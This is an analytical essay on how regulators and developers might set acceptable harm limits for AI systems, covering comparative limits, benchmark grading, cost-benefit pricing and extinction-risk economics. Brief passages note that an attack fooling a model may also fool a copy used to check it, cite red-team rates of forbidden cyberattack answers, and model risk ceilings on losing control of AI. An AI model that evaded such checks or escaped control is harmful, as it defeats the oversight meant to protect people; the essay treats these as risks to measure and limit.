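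The other requirement is evidence that safeguards fail independently. In HSE's pump example, multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 100,000 is valid only because a broken pump does not disable the shutdown system. If one AI model does the work and a copy checks it, an attack that works on the first may also work on the second, and the combined risk could be close to that of a single model. Developers can test this by attacking both layers together and comparing how often both fail with the product of their separate failure rates. Until they have done so, a claim to have met a limit of 1 in a million rests mostly on the assumption that the layers fail independently.

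## Limits set by comparison with people or existing systems

An absolute limit ignores what people would do without the AI system. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in 100 of every million conversations, while pharmacists do so in 200 of every million. A regulator with an absolute limit of 50 per million would ban the chatbot and leave people with the more dangerous source. A comparative limit would allow the chatbot because it does no more harm than what it replaces.

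The comparison can be with a competent person who does the same job, with another AI system, or with a world in which the new system does not exist. The last of these gives the system's marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm with the system − harm without it

The chatbot's marginal risk depends on what people would have done without it. If it gives 100 dangerous answers per million conversations and pharmacists give 200, then replacing a million conversations with pharmacists has a marginal risk of 100 − 200 = −100 dangerous answers, which makes people safer. But some users would never have asked a pharmacist. If a million of them would have read the leaflet in the medicine box instead and gone wrong only 30 times, the chatbot adds 70 cases.

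### Testing that a system is no worse

Medical researchers have a standard way to check a claim of "no worse", the non-inferiority test. They use it when a new drug is cheaper or gentler than an old one and only has to work about as well. No experiment can show that two rates are exactly equal, so they choose a margin m, the largest shortfall they are willing to overlook. For an AI system, the developer would have to show that

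AI harm rate < reference rate + m

The test starts from the assumption that the AI system is worse by at least m. To reject that assumption, the developer has to show that the upper confidence bound on the difference is below m.

Suppose reviewers check a million conversations with a chatbot and a million with pharmacists, and find 210 dangerous answers from the chatbot and 200 from the pharmacists. (These numbers are invented.) The difference is 10 per million, with a standard error of about √(210 + 200), or 20. The 95% upper bound is therefore 10 + 1.645 × 20, or about 43 per million. Whether the chatbot passes depends on m:

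| Margin m, per million | Highest harm rate allowed, per million | Extra dangerous answers a year that m allows, at a million conversations a day | Conversations to review on each side | Result for this chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 36,500 | 250,000 | Pass |
| 50 | 250 | 18,250 | 1 million | Pass |
| 20 | 220 | 7,300 | 6 million | Fail |
| 10 | 210 | 3,650 | 25 million | Fail |

The fourth column shows the sample size needed for a chatbot exactly as safe as the pharmacists to have an 80% chance of passing. It is roughly 12.4 × reference rate ÷ m², where m is the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the required sample.

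The reference rate plus the margin m is itself a harm limit L. In the second row, the comparison supplies 200 of the 250, but somebody still has to decide whether the other 50, which amount to 18,250 extra dangerous answers a year, are tolerable. Drug regulators partly solve this problem by estimating how much better the old drug does than a placebo and requiring the new one to keep a set share of that advantage, often half. If people with no advice made 1,000 dangerous mistakes per million, pharmacists would prevent 800 of them. A chatbot that had to keep half of that benefit would get a margin of 400, and one that had to keep 90% would get a margin of 80. This justifies a margin better than picking a round number does, but somebody still has to choose the share.

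Careless testing also makes the test easier to pass. If the reviewers miss half the errors on both sides, they count 105 and 100, and the upper bound falls from 43 to 29 per million. In most experiments carelessness hides the effect the researcher hopes to find, but here it helps the developer, who hopes to find no difference.

### How safe a driver?

Automated driving is the most developed case, because there are long records of how often people crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

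A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than an average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If the worst 10% of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other 90% would crash at 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 56%, of the average rate. A car that matched the average would then crash about 1.8 times as often as those more careful drivers. The Act gives no crash rate for a careful and competent driver, and crash statistics aren't broken down by how careful the drivers were.

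Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with human drivers in the same places. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. The researchers work for Waymo, and they had to estimate part of the human benchmark because people do not report every minor crash to the police. But gaps this large would remain even if the benchmark were quite inaccurate, and the cars would probably meet the careful-driver standard too.

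The comparison does not cover deaths, because 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to compare death rates. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had less than one death over that distance, on average. Equal average rates can also hide whether harms happen separately or together. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas a faulty software update could affect every car in a fleet at once.

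### What people accept from machines

Most people say they want machines to be considerably safer than humans. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Some judged whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving cars, and others judged the same levels for human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents would call the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about a hundred times lower than that of present traffic.

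Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) offer two explanations for why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars in *How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars*. One is algorithm aversion, a distrust of automated decisions that persists even when the machine does as well as a person. The other is that most people think they drive better than average. Someone who thinks they are much better will see a car 10% safer than the average driver as less safe than driving themselves. The second explanation weakens the case for treating survey answers as a standard, since most drivers cannot be much better than the typical one.

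The same pattern appeared among radiology staff at a hospital in Copenhagen. The hospital had begun using an AI system to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and when the system misclassified its first patient, the team realised that nobody had decided how many errors were acceptable. *Should Artificial Intelligence Have Lower Acceptable Error Rates Than Humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of the department's staff. On average, they would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from a human but only 6.8% from the AI system. The survey covered one department and a low-risk diagnosis, so the ratio matters more than the percentages, and even the ratio may not hold in other settings.

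These results imply very different limits for an AI system compared with the hypothetical pharmacists, who give 200 dangerous answers per million. A non-inferiority test with a margin of 50 allows 250 per million, the Danish ratio allows 120, the tolerable level for self-driving cars allows 40 to 50, and the broadly acceptable level allows 2. Applying a ratio from cars to medicines is crude, but the loosest limit is 125 times the strictest even though all four start from the same human record. Choosing to compare a system with people therefore does little to determine the limit.

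People have reasons besides bias to ask for more from a machine than from a person. A patient can question a doctor or complain about one, and may feel that a company profiting from the errors owes a higher standard. But a regulator who insists on a hundredfold improvement leaves people with the more dangerous option until that improvement arrives. Survey respondents do not have to live with that delay, and passengers who ride in driverless taxis may be less demanding than they are.

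### Grading chatbots against other chatbots

Testers seldom have a human record to compare chatbots with, so they compare one model with another. The best-known scheme is AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons. It sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, and other AI models judge which answers break its rules. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines the reference as a composite of the two safest "accessible" models, those with downloadable weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. For each score, the composite takes the worse of the two models' results, so that at least two models anyone can download will earn a grade of Good.

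These are the cut-offs that MLCommons was publishing in June 2026, with two invented reference rates to show their effect:

| Grade | Cut-off | If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of answers | If the reference breaks them in 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | Under 1% | Under 0.1%, the same as Excellent |
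| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 3% to 6% | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times | Over 6% | Over 0.6% |

Only the top grade, Excellent, is an absolute limit. If the reference improved from 2% to 0.2%, an unchanged chatbot that breaks the rules in 1.5% of its answers would drop from Good to Poor. If the reference fell further, to 0.05%, a chatbot at 0.1% would meet the fixed standard for Excellent, even though twice the reference's rate would otherwise earn a Fair.

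In the first English results, for models from 2024, four of the 15 systems were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. Two Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when the company's output filter was switched on, so the grade applies to the whole system, not just the model. The Chinese edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses the same cut-offs and also grades none of its 15 systems Excellent, but it does not name them. It lists three other models, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked to be left out.

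The 0.1% figure applies to deliberately hazardous prompts, sent one at a time, and not to ordinary use. The judging models also err on the side of calling answers unsafe. Comparison has an advantage here, because the models make the same kind of error about the reference, so much of it cancels out in the ratio, though not in the 0.1% figure. Even so, the uncertainty around a single chatbot's score can span more than one grade.

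MLCommons warns that a Good grade means low risk relative to accessible models, not "risk free". In February 2026 it announced plans to condense results into a risk label for company buyers and other non-specialists (MLCommons, 2026). These readers may miss the warning, since they are unlikely to look up which two small models set the standard.

A system's grade can depend more on the choice of reference than on the system itself. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tested models on 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. Under AILuminate's cut-offs, a new model that gave forbidden answers 20% of the time would be graded Very Good if the open-weight model were the reference, because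 its rate would be 0.45 times the reference rate. If either of the best two were the reference, its rate would be more than 20 times the reference rate, and it would be graded Poor.

The baseline may also never have been safe enough. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. A limit of "no worse than baseline" then permits whatever was wrong with the baseline.

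### Small increases that add up

The main objection to comparison is that the baseline moves. If each release may exceed the previous one's harm rate by a set margin, every release can pass while the harm rate climbs. Medical statisticians call this biocreep, the gradual loss of effectiveness when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before.

With a margin of 25% of the previous rate, the highest rate allowed after n releases is

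original rate × 1.25ⁿ

After ten releases, 200 dangerous answers per million could become about 1,860. Ten releases take about two years at the pace OpenAI set with its GPT-5 models. A smaller margin slows the increase, but even at 5% the rate can double in 15 releases. People might not notice the increase, either. In the pharmacist example, a real increase of 10 per million was well within the noise, and 20 such increases in a row would double the rate.

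Developers often compare a model with the one before it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "safer than its predecessor" means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". If the tests change between releases, the latest model may be no safer than the first, even if every release had an accurately reported improvement over the last.

The obvious remedy is to freeze the baseline. If every release must stay within 50 per million of the original 200, the limit remains 250 per million however many releases follow. The developer must keep the old model running to test it alongside the new one, because its old scores are a poor guide to how it handles new kinds of prompt. A frozen baseline can also become too lenient as the technology improves. The developer can instead compare each release with the safest one so far, so that the standard can tighten but never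 loosen. AILuminate does something similar by taking its reference from the safest small models available. In both cases the baseline is fixed or can only fall, so the limit looks more like an absolute one, although it was first set by comparison.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The developer need not arrange independent outside evaluations of the risk in question, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model.

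The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code sets these conditions for the reference model:

- It was on the market before the Code was published, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its risks were judged acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has its report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There is no other reasonable ground to think its risks unacceptable.

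The new model must then not raise any materially different risk scenarios. It must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer must not know of any difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. Where information is incomplete, the developer must add a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which is not defined numerically.

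Because the tests measure ability rather than harm, a developer's most capable new model will rarely qualify. The rule mostly helps with smaller or cheaper versions of a model that has already been assessed. It also guards against drift better than a simple comparison with the last release. A model that skipped parts of the assessment presumably doesn't count as fully assessed, so it should not be able to serve as the reference for the next model. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to carry out everything it skipped.

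This approach has three weaknesses. Developers may disregard "minor increases" in ability that do not materially increase the risk, but several of these could add up if the reference model also changed. Models released before the Code can serve as references without having had the full assessment. A model can also stay on the market for six months after its justification has failed, which is a long time if the model is widely used.

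### When everyone else's model is the baseline

Marginal risk can also understate the risk that AI models add together when each company treats its competitors' models as already available. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with a search engine and a 3% chance with any of five similar AI models, each from a different company. Withdrawing one model would change nothing, because the attacker would use one of the other four. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its model has zero marginal risk, even though the five together triple the attacker's chance of success.

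One careless release can therefore loosen the standard for everybody. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announced the change publicly and the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The EU Code has a similar but narrower rule, which exempts a developer from protecting a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one.

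The reasoning behind that exemption is sound only for one company's decision, with everyone else's taken as given. A thief gains little by stealing a model worse than those available for free, and a company that withholds a model while equally dangerous ones are available may give up the model's benefits without protecting anyone. But a regulator decides for all the companies and could use a world with none of the five models as the baseline. The marginal risk would then be two percentage points, which the companies would have to share.

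### Harms with no record

For a harm that has never happened, the observed reference rate is zero, and the non-inferiority test becomes

AI harm rate < 0 + m

A limit can be set as the existing risk plus a margin. A world without AI systems has no risk of such systems escaping human control, so a limit on that risk consists entirely of the margin. A regulator who wanted to avoid choosing an absolute number still has to choose one, and has no human record to suggest its size.

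Comparison is more workable for attacks with engineered diseases, because people could attempt one without AI. Researchers can give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how many complete a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. If the yearly risk is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds, and AI raises that chance from 5% to 10%, the risk doubles however many attempts there are. Experts whose estimates of the number of attempts differ a hundredfold could still agree that the risk doubles. The main advantage of comparison under deep uncertainty is that an unknown cancels out if it affects the risk with AI and the risk without it equally.

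The number of attempts cancels out of the comparison only if AI leaves it unchanged, and a tool that makes success more likely may well tempt more people to try. How much a doubling matters also depends on the original risk. Many regulators would ignore the risk added by doubling 1 in 10 million a year, but none would ignore the risk added by doubling 1 in 1,000. Deciding whether a doubling is acceptable therefore requires an estimate of the original risk, which the experts could not agree on.

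## Limits set by weighing costs and benefits

Whether people should accept a doubled risk depends partly on what they get in return. On the cost-benefit view, a regulator should keep tightening a limit as long as each further step prevents harm worth more than the benefits it removes. The acceptable rate of harm therefore depends on the system's benefits. The same rate of dangerous answers could be acceptable for a chatbot that helps doctors to catch cancers but far too high for one that writes greetings cards.

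### The penalty weight as a price

Constrained training already contains this calculation. Suppose for simplicity that tests predict real use perfectly, so that the test limit d and the harm limit L are the same number. Let V(d) be the greatest value a system can provide while causing at most d harms per million conversations. If each harm costs p, the net benefit is V(d) − p × d. It is highest where allowing slightly more harm adds as much value as it costs:

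V′(d) = p

V′(d) is the slope of V at d. Safe RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty weight λ times the cost, so at its solution, removing one more unit of cost would sacrifice λ units of reward. λ is therefore equal to V′(d), and choosing either a ceiling on harm or a penalty weight implies a value for the other.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that V never gets steeper as d rises, and that the constrained problem has the same best value as the penalised one, provided some policy can meet the limit with room to spare. Chittepu and colleagues saw the pattern in practice when they varied the weight. Policies trained with low weights exceeded the ceiling, those trained with high weights met it but gave up more helpfulness than necessary, and one weight in between produced a policy that just met it.

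In Safe RLHF, λ is in points of reward per point of cost, which can't be compared with a dollar amount such as a hospital bill, so an invented example in dollars is easier to judge. Suppose a million conversations are worth V(d) = 2√d million dollars when harm is limited to d. The best limit is where the slope, 1/√d, equals p, the cost of one unit of harm in millions of dollars, which gives d = 1/p².

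| Limit d, per million conversations | Value V(d) | Net benefit if a harm costs $0.5 million | Net benefit if a harm costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1 million | $0.875 million | $0.75 million |
| 1 | $2 million | $1.5 million | **$1 million** |
| 4 | $4 million | **$2 million** | $0 |
| 9 | $6 million | $1.5 million | −$3 million |
| 16 | $8 million | $0 | −$8 million |

If each harm is priced at $0.5 million, the best limit is 4 harms per million conversations. At $1 million it is 1, so doubling the price cuts the limit to a quarter. The same calculation can be used to find the price that a given limit implies. A regulator who allowed one harm per 100 million conversations would have priced each harm at $10 million, perhaps without realizing it.

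The fourfold cut depends on the shape of the curve. If value rose with the logarithm of d, doubling the price would only halve the limit. A developer could estimate the curve by training a system at several ceilings and measuring how useful each version is, which is much easier than finding the right price.

Comparing implied prices also shows where limits are inconsistent. Suppose one product's limit implies a price of $0.2 million per harm and another's implies $2 million for the same kind of harm. Allowing slightly more harm in the second product and equally less in the first would leave the total unchanged and gain about $1.8 million for each harm moved. This is probably the best practical argument for working out the prices, even for someone who sets limits another way.

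Some methods adjust limits during training. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes one that relaxes limits when no model can meet them all, and finds how far to relax each. For a limit on injuries, somebody would have to decide how heavily the method should penalize relaxing it.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments already put a price on preventing deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a figure of $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The figure reflects what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to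 prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people make such trade-offs when they choose jobs and buy products.

With that price and the invented curve, the best limit is one death per 200 million conversations. Under this limit, a service with a billion conversations a day could cause about five deaths a day. Supporters of absolute limits would find this appalling, but a supporter of cost-benefit analysis would ask what people would lose if the service were stricter, and whether that loss includes lives.

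The official value of preventing a death is also open to dispute. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that doubled this value for children, then withdrew it in favour of one value for all ages. The notice cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. On the invented curve, the doubled value would have made the limit for a children's chatbot four times as strict.

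The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and it does not work for large ones. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that a value of $10 million implies paying $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's average income in the US. Avoiding a 10% risk would cost $1 million, which most people do not have. For catastrophes, economists instead model how much extra consumption is worth to people as they get richer.

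### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones made the best-known calculations of this kind. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI system that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the US is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. The expected loss of life from running the system for the first year is therefore worth 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so running it is worthwhile. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. They should stop running the system when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

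How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then run the system for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed limit, however much consumption grows, and society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the total risk is 2%.

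If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's loss (12%) exceeds its gain (10%), so nobody should switch the system on at any of the three values of γ. Jones describes the 1% and 2% as "completely made up", but with γ at 1, assuming 1% instead of 2% raises the chance of extinction that society should accept from zero to one in three.

In a second model, the danger comes all at once when people adopt the system. These are the largest risks of extinction at which adopting it would still beat never adopting it:

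| What the AI system delivers | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate, with more weight on the future | 99% | 91% | 91% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption barely changes the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it greatly. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can directly offset a risk of death.

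The figures in the table are break-even points, which makes them too lax to use as limits. In the chatbot example, at $0.5 million per harm, the system breaks even at 16 harms per million conversations, but the best limit is 4. If a developer took the full 4.9% risk, the expected harm would cancel out the technology's whole expected benefit. Jones also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it.

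Later estimates vary even more. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should tolerate a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction, assuming 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and γ at 1.5. (Their text calls this 0.0028%, but their tables give a probability of 0.0028.) The tolerable risk is 45% with γ at 1 and about 1 in 87,000 with γ at 2.

Much of the gap between these results and Jones's comes from the different values they place on life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, and their results correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's analysis. Using Jones's figure in their model raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's figure is better supported because it comes from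 the official value of a statistical life.

They also show that a risk can be worth accepting and still well worth paying to reduce. With γ at 1, society would give up at least about 70% of its consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction, even though it would accept a risk much higher than 10% if that were the only way to get the benefits.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life and leaves out consumption. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligent system could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below

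1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97%

If the system added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease, then considers more realistic models in which the patient can wait for a better surgeon. In those models the best delay is usually a few years, but a very high starting risk and slow progress on safety can justify a longer one. The 97% cut-off therefore applies only to a choice between now and never, which nobody actually faces. The calculation behind it also leaves out future generations.

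Published answers range from about 1 in 87,000 to near certainty. The models help identify which assumptions matter, but a regulator could justify almost any limit by choosing among the models.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers price some disasters without a record of past ones. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government set up a programme to share the cost of extreme terrorism losses with private insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying one part of it, the annual "data call". The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from an earlier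 scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, came to more than $240 billion.

The programme costs only $4–7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues expect an AI version to calm some fears as well as raise others, because underwriters are used to discounting implausible stories. They acknowledge that a scenario with map coordinates does not capture how an AI disaster could spread worldwide and set off other disasters. They reply that insurers can learn from particular cases, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001.

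The proposal looks well worth its price, but the data call estimates only the size of a harm. Setting a limit also requires the harm's probability, because expected harm is probability times size. A $240 billion disaster has an expected cost of $24 million a year if its yearly probability is 1 in 10,000, and $2.4 billion a year if it is 1 in 100. Insured losses also leave out much of what people care about, including most of the value of the lives lost.

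Market prices might provide an estimate of the probability. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a stated disaster happens. Developers with worse safety practices would pay more interest. The bonds' prices would reflect what investors believe about the risk, but investors have no more experience of AI disasters than anyone else. Insurers that are free to leave the market are leaving it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that insurers lack data on how often AI systems cause losses and how large those losses are, and recommends a federal database of incidents.

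### Losers, irreversible losses and extreme outcomes

Total benefits can exceed total harms even when some people bear the harm without sharing the benefit. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicines gets both the benefit and the risk, but a person who dies in an epidemic that an AI system helped to start may never have used one. Economists often reply that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but this does not help the losers unless the compensation is paid. A better answer is to cap each person's risk before weighing costs and benefits, as HSE does.

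Developers who weigh the costs and benefits themselves will also leave out other people's losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy powerful AI. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and ruin would cost $1 trillion. In the paper's winner-takes-all case, a developer would deploy for a prize of about $11 billion, but society should require about $233 billion. This is more a reason to make developers liable, or to have someone else weigh the costs and benefits, than a reason not to weigh them.

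Irreversible losses are harder to deal with because nobody can compensate the dead, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay. Trout (2024) proposes that the US government insure developers against AI disasters and charge them according to risk, but concedes that governments could not cover existential losses. Putting a price on such losses can still guide a decision beforehand, provided that the calculation includes the value of waiting, which matters more when mistakes are harder to undo. Suppose a system is worth $100 billion if safe, would do $1,000 billion of damage if not, and has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Launching now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = $45 billion, so a calculation that ignores the option to wait favours launching. If a year's delay would reveal whether the system was safe and reduce its value to $90 billion, waiting and launching only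 if it was safe would be worth 0.95 × 90 = $85.5 billion.

Cost-benefit analysis is least reliable for extreme outcomes whose probability is unknown. Suppose a service's everyday harms cost $50 million a year, and experts' estimates of the yearly chance that it contributes to a $10 trillion disaster range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. The expected cost of the disaster is then between $1 million and $10 billion a year, or from a fiftieth of the cost of the everyday harms to 200 times that cost. At the high end, the everyday harms hardly affect the total, however carefully they are measured.

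Extreme benefits cause the same problem. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less, unlimited consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and prefers values of γ that put a ceiling on wellbeing. But if the model includes neither discounting nor longer lives, even unlimited consumption justifies no risk. Defenders of the method can say that it at least shows where people disagree, and that a regulator could use it to weigh common harms while treating catastrophes separately. Both points seem right, but treating catastrophes separately gives up the claim that a single calculation can set every limit.

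### Rules that need no single probability

Under deep uncertainty, a regulator can look for a limit that holds up whichever model is right. Suppose experts cannot agree whether a harm costs $0.25 million, $1 million or $4 million, and refuse to attach probabilities to the three. The earlier curve gives these net benefits per million conversations:

| Limit d, per million conversations | If a harm costs $0.25 million | If it costs $1 million | If it costs $4 million |
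|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $4 million | −$8 million | −$56 million |
| 1 | $1.75 million | $1 million | −$2 million |
| 0.25 | $0.94 million | $0.75 million | $0 |
| 0.0625 | $0.48 million | $0.44 million | $0.25 million |

One rule is to choose the limit whose worst result is least bad. Here that limit is 0.0625, which gains at least $0.25 million whatever a harm costs. The rule needs no probabilities, but it is very sensitive to which models are on the list. Adding one expert who thought that a harm cost $40 million would lower the limit by a factor of 100. The rule also cannot be used to choose between options that all have the same worst case, for instance if AI might cause human extinction but might also prevent it.

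A regulator can guard against the worst case without banning a technology. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who does not know what developers will learn about a technology's dangers as they work. The best guarantee then comes from a fixed tax on development up to a hard quota. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that people can learn by waiting as well as by building. It finds that the best guarantee is then a cap on how fast developers may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

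Another rule is to choose a limit that gives acceptable results in every model, even if it is best in none. A regulator who wanted no loss in any column, and at least $0.7 million in the first two, would choose 0.25. That limit gives up the guaranteed gain in the worst column in exchange for nearly twice as much in the others. Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable, but that standard is easier to debate than the probability of a disaster.

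*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a proposed cap of about 1% a month on the risk of losing control of AI. Regulators don't know how quickly safety research reduces this risk. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times over the cap without protection. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, bringing the risk down to the cap takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. A deadline meant to preserve the lead over a rival allows 30 months. A regulator can therefore promise to meet both the cap and the deadline only if it can rule out that safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

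One policy that keeps both promises leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. Gan reports the risk and the loss separately, without converting one into the other. Readers can then put their own monetary value on the risk, or decide that an 8% chance of catastrophe is intolerable whatever the benefit.

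In a later paper, Jones estimated how much a country should spend each year to reduce extinction risk from AI, counting only people now alive. He ran 10 million simulations in which the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending all varied. The best amount averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the highest risk considered from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of simulations in which the best amount was at least 1% rose to 86.5%. The case for spending at least 1% therefore depends much less on the assumed range of risks than the average does.

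## The case against numerical limits

Published estimates of how much extinction risk is worth accepting differ widely, which supports the view that nobody should put a number on such risks. On this view, a numerical limit makes a guess look like a measurement when the probabilities are unknown, so developers should rely instead on capability thresholds, red lines and safety cases. A red line is an outcome or action that a developer commits to never allowing, and a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

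### Why companies prefer capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives the industry's reasons in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The paper compares several things that a threshold could measure. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a small, efficient model can be more dangerous than a large one. The probability of harm is most directly linked to what people care about, but it is hard to estimate because AI has a short accident record and complex effects on society.

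Capability thresholds are a compromise, because testers can check for a capability without estimating the probability of a disaster. The forum expects risk thresholds to become more useful if estimates improve, so it objects to today's estimates rather than to numerical limits in principle.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that numerical estimates for AI often come from experts instead of records of past failures. Aviation regulators deal mainly with accidents, while AI developers also have to allow for deliberate misuse.

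The forum's members describe the evidence fairly, even though they have an interest in this conclusion. A capability threshold leaves a company more discretion than a harm limit that outsiders could check.

### How a precise number can mislead

A numerical limit can encourage both gaming and false confidence. Suppose a regulator limits each model's chance of contributing to a mass killing to 1 in 100,000 per year. A developer estimates the chance by multiplying five guesses, such as how many people will attempt an attack and how often the safeguards will fail. The estimate is 1 in 20,000, which is above the limit, so the model fails.

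The developer then reconsiders each guess and lowers it by 40%. Experts would struggle to object, because any of the guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of 3. But together the five changes multiply the estimate by 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so it falls to about 1 in 257,000. The model passes comfortably, although it has not changed and nobody has lied.

An honest estimate can mislead too. Suppose it combines five guesses, each as likely to be too high as too low, and each with a 95% chance of being no more than 3 times too low. If the errors are independent, the toxicologists' rule for combining them gives the estimate a 95% chance of being no more than 3^√5, or about 12, times too low. An estimate of 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit, would therefore give slightly less than 95% confidence that the model meets the limit.

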